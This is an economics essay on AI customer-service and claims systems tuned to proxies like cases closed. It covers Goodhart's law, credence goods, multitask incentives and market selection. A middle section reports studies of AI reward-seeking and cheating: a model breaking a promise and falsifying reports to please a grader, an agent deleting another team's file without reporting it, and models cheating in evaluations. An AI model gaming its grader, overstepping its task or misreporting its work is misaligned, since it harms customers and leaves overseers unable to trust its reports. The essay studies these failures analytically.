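# Market competition and AI systems that cut costs by lowering hidden quality

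## Cheap proxies, hidden quality and competition among firms

Many companies now use AI systems to answer customers, sort complaints and decide insurance claims. Checking whether such a system handled a case well takes time and money, while counting the cases it closed costs almost nothing, so companies often judge the systems by the counts. Customers usually know even less, since they choose a company before they learn how it will treat them when something goes wrong. Firms that serve people badly normally lose business to competitors, but they may gain it when customers cannot see the bad service and the firm saves money by providing it.

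In an illustrative example, two firms sell the same broadband subscription, support included, and both charge 10 per unit of service. At the careful firm, staff stay with a case until the customer's connection works, and a unit costs the firm 8. The other firm uses an AI system for support that closes cases more cheaply but solves fewer of them, and a unit costs it 6. The careful firm earns 2 on each unit and its rival earns 4. A customer comparing them sees the same price and the same promise of round-the-clock help. The difference in problems solved is hidden quality, the part of a service's value that the buyer cannot observe when choosing and sometimes never observes.

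The equal price is a natural assumption. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026), which simulates a market for AI products, also has a single posted price, because sellers of bad systems imitate sellers of good ones. Some of the bad systems match the good ones on measured accuracy and are worse only at generalizing to new cases.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The cheaper firm judges its AI system by the number of cases closed, while its customers want their problems solved. Cases closed is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants, and a firm can easily close a case without solving the problem. Ada, a company that sells AI customer-service software and promotes a rival metric, points out that a chat that goes in circles or ends without an answer can still count as "contained", the industry's word for a contact that never reached a human agent. CX Today's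 *Why AI Trained to Say “No” Is Failing Your Customers* similarly distinguishes resolving 70% of contacts to the customer's satisfaction from deflecting 70% of calls.

This does not mean that firms should give up proxies, and *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) argues that hardly any organization could. An organization cannot observe many of its goals directly or foresee everything an action will lead to, and it has to rank its options, which pushes it towards a single number. A support department, for example, cannot directly observe whether each customer's router works.

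A proxy tends to become less reliable once it is made a target. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, argued that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it for control. The better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern's 1997 paper on auditing in British universities, *‘Improving ratings’*. Both versions are called Goodhart's law. John and colleagues illustrate it with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for rat tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats began to appear in the city, and some people bred rats for the reward.

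In their account, two conditions create the pressure: someone must reward or select on the proxy, and there must be ways to raise the proxy that do nothing for the goal. These ways often cost less, so it is reasonable to assume that the worse firm has the lower cost. They also stress that the failure is often only partial, so a proxy can lose some of its connection with the goal and still be useful.

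*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which could occur in a support department. Suppose the firm tries several versions of its AI system and keeps the one that closes the most cases. Part of that version's lead will be luck, such as an easier batch of customers, so it will solve fewer problems than its score suggests. This is the "regressional" effect, which occurs with any imperfect measure. The "extremal" effect may arise if the firm then pushes closures to a level that no human team ever reached, where the old link between closing cases and solving problems may not hold. The firm might also cause a "causal" failure by hiding the button that summons a human agent, which raises closures directly but solves nothing. Finally, the failure is "adversarial" if the firm pays an outside vendor per closed case and the vendor,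 for its own gain, closes cases that haven't been resolved.

How much damage this does depends on where the firm started. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth models a case where the proxy covers only some of the features that matter and resources are limited. Maximizing the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources used on it could have gone to the proxy instead. In a two-feature example, let x be the feature the proxy covers, y the one it omits, and x + y the true value. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The true value is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Maximizing x alone leads to y = 0 and x ≈ 4.25, for a total of about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 for a firm that started with 3 of each feature, but a small gain from 4 for one that started with 2 of each.

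A firm with very long phone queues might well improve its service, at least for a while, by trying to close more cases. Neth's condition for harm, Actual Balance, requires that at least one feature the proxy omits is currently above its minimum, and that every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current state. A firm that already solves most of its customers' problems plausibly meets this condition. But the result concerns the long run and doesn't establish how quickly the harm would occur.

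### What a buyer can find out, and when

Quality can be hidden from buyers to different degrees. Economists classify goods by when the buyer learns their quality, an approach that Phillip Nelson began in 1970. The buyer can judge a search good by inspecting it before paying, but learns the quality of an experience good only by using it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes and wine, respectively, as examples. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is the standard example, because the customer can typically tell afterwards whether the repair was sufficient but not whether it was necessary (Chiu and Karni, 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*).

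There is some evidence that this ignorance harms people. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. We would expect this pattern if sellers oversell to buyers who cannot check, though doctors may also just like surgery less than other people do.

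A support chat is mostly an experience good. A customer whose connection still fails after the chat knows that the support didn't work, but learns this only after signing up, perhaps many months later. Buyers' power to punish bad support depends heavily on how long they take to notice and react. Some chats are closer to credence goods. If the AI system tells a customer that the warranty does not cover a fault and the customer drops the matter, they may never learn whether the answer was right.

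An insurance claim is much closer to the credence end. With a car repair, the customer can usually tell when the mechanic has done too little, because the car still does not run, so the main worry is paying for too much. An insurer, by contrast, saves money by paying too little, and the policyholder cannot readily tell when a refusal is wrong, because the letter is much the same whether the policy excluded the treatment or the software misread the file. Policyholders who never make a claim learn nothing about how the insurer handles claims.

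Economic theory does not settle whether competition protects buyers of credence goods. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, competition protects them at no cost if customers are alike, if getting diagnosis and treatment from the same expert is much cheaper, and if customers can either verify which treatment they received or hold the expert liable for an inadequate one. Chiu and Karni model two competing suppliers whose customers differ in patience and in the cost of getting a second opinion, and find no fraud-free equilibrium.

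Hidden quality can also shrink a market, because buyers may choose not to buy. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) reports simulated credence markets in which language models played both the experts and the customers. Even when customers could verify which treatment they got, none approached an expert. Most experts had set prices that gave them an incentive to always provide the cheap treatment, and customers, expecting a 50% chance of getting too little treatment, did better by staying out. Households find it harder to go without broadband or health insurance, so the two-firm example assumes that they keep buying.

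### Cheaper and worse, with the buyer's knowledge

None of this makes a cheaper, worse service objectionable in itself. Budget airlines, for example, rely on customers who accept worse service for a lower fare. Suppose a customer knows that the AI system's support is worth 1 less per unit to them than the careful firm's, and the system saves the firm using it 2 per unit. That firm can cut its price from 10 to 8.5, which leaves the customer 0.5 better off and gives the firm a margin of 2.5, compared with the careful firm's 2.

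If the loss to the customer is instead 3, an informed customer would pay at most 7 for the cheaper service. The firm would then earn at most 1, and the careful service would win. So when buyers are informed, the cheaper service can beat the careful one only if it saves the firm more than the customer loses.

This test fails when the firm hides the loss. The firm can then leave the price at 10 and keep the whole saving of 2, while the customer bears the whole loss, whether it is 1, 3 or 5. Evidence that an AI system solves fewer problems than the staff it replaced is therefore only part of a case against it. The case also depends on what customers understood when they signed up and whether they paid less.

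### Mistake, profit and market selection

Critics of AI systems that cut costs by lowering hidden quality often conflate three claims: that firms deploy these systems by mistake, that firms profit from them, and that market competition makes the firms using them grow. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a firm can deploy such a system by mistake without profiting from it, or profit from it without growing.

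To show that a system is a mistake, one has to show that it harms the firm by the firm's own standards. Large organizations harm themselves in this way fairly often. John and colleagues cite a bank that began paying branch managers for customer satisfaction and soon found it was rewarding some of its least profitable branches. An AI system that closes cases but drives away customers worth more than the savings would be the same kind of error. Competition corrects such errors. If a firm's internal measures drift too far from what keeps it in business, its profits fall, and it changes course or goes bankrupt. The mistakes observed at any moment may be ones the market has not yet had time to correct.

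A count of closed cases is not enough to support the claim about profit. The unit cost of 6 also has to include repeat calls, refunds and any fines. If these add 2 per unit, the advantage over the careful firm is gone. CX Network's *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?* recommends counting how many "contained" customers call back about the same issue within 48 or 72 hours. This check also helps to distinguish a mistake from a deliberate policy, since the seller may be able to see quality that buyers can't. A firm that never counted may not know what its system does, but one that found many repeat calls and kept the system unchanged has probably concluded that it is profitable.

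Customers can be harmed even when firms earn no unusual profits. The textbook chapter *Asymmetric Information* gives the example of a worthless insect repellent. Buyers overrate it and still pay too much after competition among producers has eliminated any profit from the deception. If the two-firm example included several firms with a cost of 6, they might bid the price down to 7. Each would then earn a margin of only 1, and the careful firm, with its cost of 8, would lose money on every unit it sold.

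That squeeze is one route to market selection, in which an industry changes because some firms grow and others shrink, rather than because firms change what they do. (Market selection acts on the firms that deploy AI models, but writing on AI also applies the word "selection" to the models themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts training as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems, because it shapes which behaviors survive inside a model.) The other route is for a firm to keep its price unchanged and use its larger margin to grow. The firm that earns 4 per unit has twice as much to spend on advertising and new capacity as the firm that earns 2, and how quickly it gains on its rival depends on how much of the margin it turns into growth.

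Competition can favor firms that serve their customers badly when buyers discover quality late or never. John and colleagues observe that profitability forces firms to make things that consumers find useful, because profit depends on whether consumers buy them. But consumers buy according to the quality they expect, so bad service need not reduce sales if they can't detect it in time. The same pressure that removes a firm whose proxy hurts its profits can then help a firm grow if its proxy hurts only its customers. John and colleagues also treat profit itself as a proxy for welfare that can fail.

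Establishing that this happens in a given industry requires evidence that firms serving the proxy gained market share over time from firms that did not, and that they grew because of the cost savings rather than a better network or a larger advertising budget that they would have had anyway. High margins at the firms with AI systems are not enough, since a firm can pay its profits out to shareholders and stay the same size. A fall in average quality is not enough either. If every broadband company installed the same system in the same year, customers everywhere would get worse support, but the cause would be adoption rather than market selection, because no firm would have gained on any other.

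## How a firm's AI system comes to serve a proxy

The cheaper broadband company can end up providing worse support even if nobody there wants that. An executive sets a target, a vendor writes a contract, a dashboard shows a number, and engineers tune the system to improve that number. At each step the company replaces something it cannot easily observe with something it can count.

### From the target to the tuned system

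Suppose an executive wants to cut the cost of the support department without harming service. The accounts show exactly what the staff cost, but not how many customers got their connection back. The executive therefore asks for 40% fewer contacts to reach staff by the end of the year, and "without harming service" remains a hope with no number attached. (Insurers can do the same with a length-of-stay target for claims staff.)

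Support staff are the most likely to object, because they meet the customers who come back, but they may have little say. Chief executives and technology chiefs, rather than support teams, tend to decide whether to buy AI support agents, according to a TBPN Digest (2025) summary of an interview with Eoghan McCabe, chief executive of Intercom, which sells an agent called Fin. Support teams do have an obvious interest in not adopting the technology, as the summary notes, but they also know best which closed cases were never solved.

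A vendor that charges for results needs a result that both it and the firm can check in the chat log. The log records the customer's last message but not whether the customer's router works, so the contract ties payment to a pattern in the conversation.

The dashboard then reports standard measures such as the containment rate, which is the share of contacts that never reach a human agent. Another is average handle time, the average time agents spend on a contact, including holds and writing it up. It falls when agents find faults faster, but also when they stop looking sooner. And it can rise even when nobody is working any worse. If staff take 60 easy calls of 4 minutes and 40 hard ones of 14, they average 8 minutes. Once an AI system takes the easy calls, the staff's average rises to 14.

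Finally, engineers tune the system, for example by changing how many times it tries to answer before it offers to transfer the customer to a person. Suppose version A offers a transfer after one failed answer and version B after three. Suppose also that staff solve 90% of the cases that reach them. For every 1,000 customers, the results might be as follows.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
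| Never reach staff | 600 | 750 |
| Solved by the AI system | 500 | 520 |
| Solved by staff | 360 | 225 |
| Solved in total | 860 | 745 |

An engineer who sees only the dashboard will choose version B because its containment rate is higher, 75% against 60%. Version B also solves slightly more problems by itself, but 115 fewer customers get their problem solved overall, because more of them give up before they reach someone who could help.

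### What counts as a resolution

Vendors know that containment is a crude measure, and several of them sell "resolutions" instead. Under the terms for Fin, a resolution occurs when, after Fin's last answer, the customer either confirms that the answer was satisfactory (a confirmed resolution) or leaves without asking for further help (an assumed resolution), which includes leaving without replying.

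Resolution is still a stricter measure than containment. A conversation counts as resolved only if Fin gave an actual answer and the customer didn't ask for more help, which includes asking a follow-up question or requesting a person. If a customer asks for a person and gives up while waiting, the conversation is contained but not resolved.

Buyers can easily miss the assumed half of the definition. Stripe, the payments company that handles billing for Fin, mentions both halves in one customer story. In another, *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, it says the charge applies only when the customer confirms.

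Users have also disputed what counts as a resolution. According to an older Intercom help page, from 2025, a conversation still counted as resolved if the customer asked a follow-up question and staff answered it. In a thread on Intercom's user forum, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, one user complains that Fin gets the credit for conversations that staff finished. Another replies that Intercom does not bill for an assumed resolution if the same customer returns and talks to staff within a set time.

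Intercom charges a standard 99 cents for each conversation Fin resolves, however many questions Fin answers. If every customer who never reaches staff has received an answer and left quietly, the vendor earns $594 per 1,000 customers from version A and $742.50 from version B, even though version B helps fewer people. This incentive has probably become stronger. When Fin launched, each resolution cost Intercom about $1.20, more than the price, but McCabe now describes the margins as "very, very healthy", according to TBPN Digest.

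The buyer can also gain from false resolutions, even though it pays a fee for each one. Suppose a case that reaches staff costs the buyer $6. Version A then costs $2,994 per 1,000 customers, including fees, and version B costs $2,242.50. With version B, the buyer saves $751.50 by leaving 115 more customers without a solution, or about $6.50 for each of them. The saving almost disappears if nearly all of them call back and reach staff, but the buyer keeps most of it if most of them put up with the fault.

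Pricing per resolution is still better than some alternatives. A flat fee per conversation would pay the vendor as much for a useless answer as for a good one, even when the customer immediately asked for a person. Paying only for confirmed resolutions would leave the vendor unpaid for many good answers, because many satisfied customers close the window without saying thanks. Vendors can also charge for some handoffs, which weakens their incentive to avoid them. My AskAI's *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained*, a rival vendor's guide, reports that Intercom also charges 99 cents when Fin hands a customer to a person at the end of a procedure the buyer set up.

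### Rewarding one task out of two

Economists studied this problem in human employees long before AI support agents existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee whose job has several parts, only some of which the employer can measure well. Factory workers paid by the piece may produce more at the expense of quality. Critics of paying teachers by test scores expect teachers to neglect students' curiosity and writing in favor of the basic skills the tests cover.

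A two-task version fits a support department. Let a be a human agent's effort on closing cases and b the effort on checking that the fix works. The employer sees only a noisy measure of a, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus s per unit of that measure. The agent chooses a and b to maximize s·a − C(a, b), where C is the personal cost of the effort. The employer looks for the bonus that maximizes the joint surplus of both parties:

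B(a, b) − C(a, b) − ½rs²σ²

Here B is the value of the work, r is the agent's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the noise. The last term is the cost of making the agent's pay unpredictable.

As an example, let C = ½a² + ½b² + ½ab − 6(a + b). The term ½ab makes each task harder the more the agent does of the other. The term −6(a + b) represents the agent's satisfaction from doing the job, which is why it does some of both tasks even without a bonus. The agent's best choice is a = 4 + (4/3)s and b = 4 − (2/3)s, so each increase in the bonus reduces the effort the agent puts into checking. Suppose a unit of closing is worth 1.

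| Bonus s | Closing a | Checking b | Value if a unit of checking is worth 1 | Value if it is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

In all three rows the measured output rises with the bonus, and the employer cannot tell from it whether the value of the work is rising or falling. If a unit of closing is worth v and a unit of checking is worth w, the best bonus is

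s = (v − ½w) / (1 + ¾rσ²)

The best bonus is zero when checking is worth exactly twice as much as closing, and any positive bonus does harm when checking is worth more than that. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude more generally that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer has a good measure of one task. Incentives on the measured task should be weaker when the tasks that compete for an employee's attention are harder to measure.

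Risk aversion makes the best bonus smaller, but incentives can go wrong even when the employee does not mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom credit George Baker with the point that this can happen when the employer cannot observe the value of the work well enough. In the model in Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), an imperfect measure leads the employee to put effort into the wrong situations. A support agent who can tell which cases will close quickly might work hard on those and neglect the customers with the worst faults.

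### When the agent is software

*Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity* (Braganza, John and colleagues, 2024) argues that proxy failures in human organizations and in AI are the same phenomenon. The multitask model carries over to software, but some of its terms change.

An AI system draws no wage and has no rent to pay, so r is zero. That removes one of the two reasons for a weak bonus, so a firm may push software towards a target harder than it would push its staff. The tasks may also conflict less for software. A person who spends ten minutes testing a line cannot close another case in that time, whereas an AI system could perhaps test every line for a few cents. Without the term ½ab, a bonus for closing would not reduce checking.

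Some conflicts would remain even if the system had unlimited time, however. Handing a customer to a person lowers the containment rate by definition. The human agent does 4 units of checking without a bonus because the agent finds the work satisfying. The nearest equivalent in an AI system is whatever helpfulness its developer trained into it, together with the firm's instructions. Tuning the system for closures could weaken both.

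Training adds another gap between what a firm wants and what its AI system does. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a training objective is only a proxy for what the developer wants, and that the trained model does not fully satisfy even the objective, because it has limited capacity, learns from a finite sample, and stops training before it reaches the best solution. For example, a vision model that has learned to recognize insects mostly from photographs with foliage may fail when an insect appears on another background. A support system could learn from past chats that customers are satisfied and stop writing after short, confident answers, and then give such answers to customers with unusual faults. Maier and colleagues also argue that strong optimization for the proxy will plausibly work against the goal by default. Whether this happens depends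 on how hard the firm optimizes, and they argue that nobody can tell in advance how much optimization is too much.

### Models that pursue the score

There is now evidence that AI models sometimes pursue a measure at the expense of the task even when neither the firm nor the vendor directs them to. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model may learn to produce what the grader rewards instead of what its developers or users want. This "reward-seeking" is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what developers and users want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that is trying to do the task.

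*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model chooses an option because the grader prefers it or because the model has a general taste for it. The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and the developer or users prefer the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies follow the grader, the model is probably responding to what it has learned about the grader.

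They applied the test to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model became more likely to follow the grader on coding style as the run progressed. The balance between the other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, a late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time. When the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted finished tasks, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78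 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence that more training on a score can make a model more sensitive to it. It does not show how common the effect is in finished products, because the finding about training over time comes from one training run, mostly short programming tasks, and model versions without the safety training that a released model would receive. The strength of the effect also varies between models. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that others had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one measure of coding style, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

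In tests, some released models cheat often and others rarely. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, the rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

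| Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but sampling error of that size could not explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

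If cheaper models cheated more, a firm trying to cut costs would tend to buy the models with the least trustworthy scores. The table gives some reason to suspect that they do. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are often cheap to run, did badly, and Google generally uses the name Flash for its cheaper models. But the data cannot establish this, because the tracker's results don't include prices and the models also differ in developer, age and training. Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, which suggests that a developer can change the rate a lot from one version to the next. A proper test would compare models of different prices from the same developer and generation.

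Other evidence also points to training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, where it had not prompted any model to cheat. All five models tried to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. According to the report, AISI thinks cheating depends largely on how developers train a model, not only on how capable it is.

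None of these tests involved customers with broken routers. An agent that deletes another team's file has gone outside its task, but a support system that closes an unsolved case may be doing what the firm tuned it to do. The tests still show that a firm should not rely on a model to behave well when the measure it is tuned to is bad.

### Rewarding what the first measure misses

A manager could fairly reply that sensible firms track complaints, repeat contacts and lost customers as well as closed cases, and can reward improvements in those too. The multitask model supports this reply. If the employer in the numerical case could also measure checking, and paid a bonus of 3 for each task, the agent would put 6 units of effort into each, up from 4 without a bonus. With a bonus of 3 for closing alone, checking fell to 2.

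Firms can also divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should group easily measured tasks into one job and the others into another, with stronger incentives in the first. A broadband company could let the AI system answer customers and pay a separate reviewer a fixed wage to call back a random sample of those whose cases the system closed. How often the company checks will depend on what checking costs. AI may or may not lower that cost as fast as the cost of answering. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that rules can replace incentives where performance is hard to measure. The company could forbid any version of the system that hides the option to reach a human agent.

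Simple precautions can also reduce cheating by the models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that score the work. Closing off the easy shortcuts cut the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed as many tasks as before. However, models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder ones, so a support system that doesn't cheat in a trial with routine questions could still cheat on difficult faults.

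The additional measures also have weaknesses. A firm can reduce complaints by making it harder to complain. Repeat contacts are more informative, and a firm can build them into the price by refusing to pay the vendor when a customer soon returns to staff. But they miss customers who give up or who return after the period the firm tracks. The firm ultimately cares about lost customers, but a customer may cancel a year after the bad chat, and may have left because of a price rise or a move. None of these measures will detect a wrong answer about the warranty if the customer believes it and stays.

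## How markets select among firms' routines

Whether the cheaper broadband company gains on its rivals depends on its earnings. Its managers' intentions matter only to the extent that they affect those earnings.

### Profit as the test, whatever firms intend

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that the usual assumption that firms maximize profits gives a firm no usable instruction when the future is uncertain. Each choice leads to a range of possible profits, and the ranges overlap. If one plan has a higher average profit and another has a smaller risk of ruin, neither is "the maximum". Economists can still say which firms will last, because firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whether the result came from reasoning or luck.

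Alchian imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has gas stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be traveling later, even though no traveler chose with foresight. If the gasoline supply moves to a different road, the traffic pattern changes even though no traveler has changed route.

He applies the same reasoning to wages. If wages rise, firms that already used less labor relative to capital gain a cost advantage and a better chance of survival, so the industry shifts towards capital even if every businessman tells an interviewer that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. By the same logic, the quality of support across the broadband industry could fall even if every manager surveyed sincerely denied cutting it.

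Markets favor firms that do better than their actual competitors, even if every firm performs poorly. Luck also plays a large part. Alchian illustrates this with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and match coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is back to even. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long-lived firm may therefore have done nothing especially right, and a firm that grew after installing an AI system may have grown for some other reason.

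Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a firm prospers and gains the resources to expand whenever its conduct happens to match what a rational and well-informed profit maximizer would do. Otherwise, he said, it tends to lose resources, and only outside money can keep it going. He concluded that economists could assume that firms maximize profits, even if habit or chance actually guides them (quoted in Blume and Easley, 2002, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*). *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* notes that Alchian's claim is much milder, since he expected selection to produce only relatively superior conduct.

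Neither argument shows that the surviving conduct is good for customers who cannot tell what they are buying.

### When selection fails to find the most profitable firms

The economist Sidney Winter challenged Friedman's argument in his doctoral dissertation. In *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964), he asked what would have to be true for selection to produce an industry of profit maximizers. Winter recalls in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (2016) that in his simple models of an industry, Friedman's conclusion depended on several assumptions Friedman had not mentioned.

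Markets can select among routines only if firms' conduct persists. Friedman allowed that a firm might act at random, but if a firm picks its conduct afresh each year, this year's profit enlarges a firm that will do something else next year, and no conduct spreads. AI customer service probably meets this condition because the firm keeps the same target and the same contract, even though the vendor may replace the underlying model several times a year.

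Profitable firms must also expand, and the ranking of firms by profit must stay the same while they expand. Blume and Easley quote a warning from Winter's later work with Richard Nelson that this ranking may change with market conditions. In the broadband example, the cheap firm's cost advantage is 2 per unit. If the vendor of its AI system raised fees by 3 per unit, the careful firm would become more profitable. The vendor might do that once many firms depended on the system, so a routine can lose its advantage because it has spread.

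Blume and Easley find that, in a market where firms can grow only out of retained earnings, profit maximizers drive out less profitable firms if all the owners are equally patient. When patience differs, the outcome depends on each firm's rate of return multiplied by its owner's discount factor, the weight the owner gives to next year's consumption relative to this year's. Suppose one firm turns each dollar into $1.40 within a year, and its owner has a discount factor of 0.8. A second firm turns each dollar into $1.20, and its owner has a discount factor of 0.95. The products are 1.12 and 1.14, so the less profitable firm eventually dominates because its owner reinvests more.

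Blume and Easley show that an industry can cycle forever and waste resources even when only profit maximizers survive. As firms grow, prices change, and this changes which firms are most profitable. Their model assumes that consumers have perfect foresight and that sellers hide nothing.

Outside investors do not ensure that markets select efficient firms. If all investors forecast correctly, they never fund an unprofitable firm, so the market has none to eliminate. If their forecasts differ, Blume and Easley find cases in which investors with mistaken beliefs grow wealthier and keep inefficient firms in business indefinitely. A broadband company with an AI system could therefore expand for years because investors like AI, whether or not the system saves any money.

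*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models firms whose earnings fluctuate and that fail when their reserves run out. The policy that maximizes the expected value of payments to the owners leaves only limited reserves, so a firm that follows it is certain to fail eventually, after a long enough run of bad luck. Firms that hold back more cash have some chance of lasting forever. After a long time, therefore, almost all the survivors are firms that did not maximize profits. A broadband company might outlast a more profitable rival simply because it keeps larger reserves.

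The economist Tjalling Koopmans, whom Blume and Easley quote, concluded from such difficulties that if selection is the reason to believe that firms maximize profits, economists should model selection itself and see what follows.

### Routines, investment and search

Winter and Nelson (1982) built models of this kind in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. Their firms seek profit by following routines rather than by calculating the best possible action. A routine is a firm's settled way of doing a task, including any software that does it. Routines persist, and other firms can copy them.

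A company's costs and profits depend on its actual routine, which may differ from its written one. Winter distinguishes the "nominal" routine, a description of how to do something, from the true one, the pattern of behavior that recurs. For example, a broadband company's manual might require the AI system to pass difficult cases to staff, while in practice the system delays the transfer.

Nelson (1995), in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change*, describes three types of routine in evolutionary models of firms. Operating routines determine what a firm produces and how, given its current capacity. Investment routines determine how much it expands or contracts in response to its profits. Search routines determine how it looks for better methods, either by developing its own or studying its competitors.

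The model then runs in rounds. Suppose the careful broadband firm starts with capacity for 950 customers and the cheap one with capacity for 50. Operating routines fix their costs and the market sets the price, so their margins are again 2 and 4. Suppose also that the investment routine turns each unit of margin into 10% growth per year. After a year, the careful firm has expanded by 20%, to 1,140 customers, and the cheap firm by 40%, to 70. The cheap firm's market share has risen from 5% to 5.8%.

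The firms then search for better routines, and the results depend partly on chance. The careful firm may notice its rival's lower costs and try the same system, find an improvement of its own, or find nothing. The next round begins with the new capacities and any new routines. The firms now have 1,210 places to sell. If demand has not grown as fast, the price falls, say to 9. Margins fall to 1 and 3, and the firms grow by 10% and 30%, so the gap between their growth rates is still 20 percentage points.

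In Winter and Nelson's simulations, profitable firms gain advantages that make further success more likely, and an industry of equal-sized firms tends to become concentrated. Concentration grows less when firms search mainly by imitating each other. For AI support, stable market shares would therefore not show that quality had been maintained, because the firms may all have copied the same cheap system.

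Customers in such a market can choose only between firms, not individual routines. *The Firm as an Interactor* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2004) treats firms as the units that compete in the market and routines as what they pass on to each other. Whether a routine survives and spreads depends on how the whole firm does. A company with the fastest network in town may grow despite terrible support, and its support routine then reaches more customers.

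Nelson thinks the model is poorly suited to sectors such as medical care, where professional judgment or politics may decide which practices survive. Health insurance is a mixed case because insurers compete for members, but doctors, employers and regulators also influence which practices an insurer can keep using.

### The replicator equation

A simple equation isolates the part of this process that comes from growth. Let s be a routine's share of the market and f its fitness, which here means only the rate at which it grows. Let F be the average fitness in the industry, weighting each routine by its market share. The replicator equation is

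ds/dt = s(f − F)

A routine gains share when it grows faster than average and loses share when it grows more slowly. "Fitness" here refers only to this relative growth, so a routine can be fit even while its customers have no connection.

With two routines, of fitness f₁ and f₂, the equation becomes

ds/dt = s(1 − s)(f₁ − f₂)

The cheap firm's margin of 4 gives it a fitness of 0.4, and the careful firm's margin of 2 gives it 0.2. Because of this difference of 0.2 a year, the ratio of the cheap firm's share to the careful firm's grows by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, every year. The ratio starts at 5 to 95, or 1/19, and reaches 1, when the firms have equal shares, after ln(19)/0.2 ≈ 14.7 years.

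The cheap firm's share grows slowly at first. It is still below 9% after three years, then reaches 28% after ten, 51% after fifteen and 74% after twenty. It gains about one percentage point a year at the start and five points a year when the firm has half the market. After three years, a researcher would struggle to distinguish this growth from the effect of a good advertising campaign.

Growth rates of 20% and 40% are too high for a mature market, but only the difference between them affects market shares. If the total number of customers is constant, the price has to fall until the average firm stops growing. At the start, that price is about 7.9, the average cost per unit. The careful firm then shrinks by 1% a year and the cheap firm grows by 19%.

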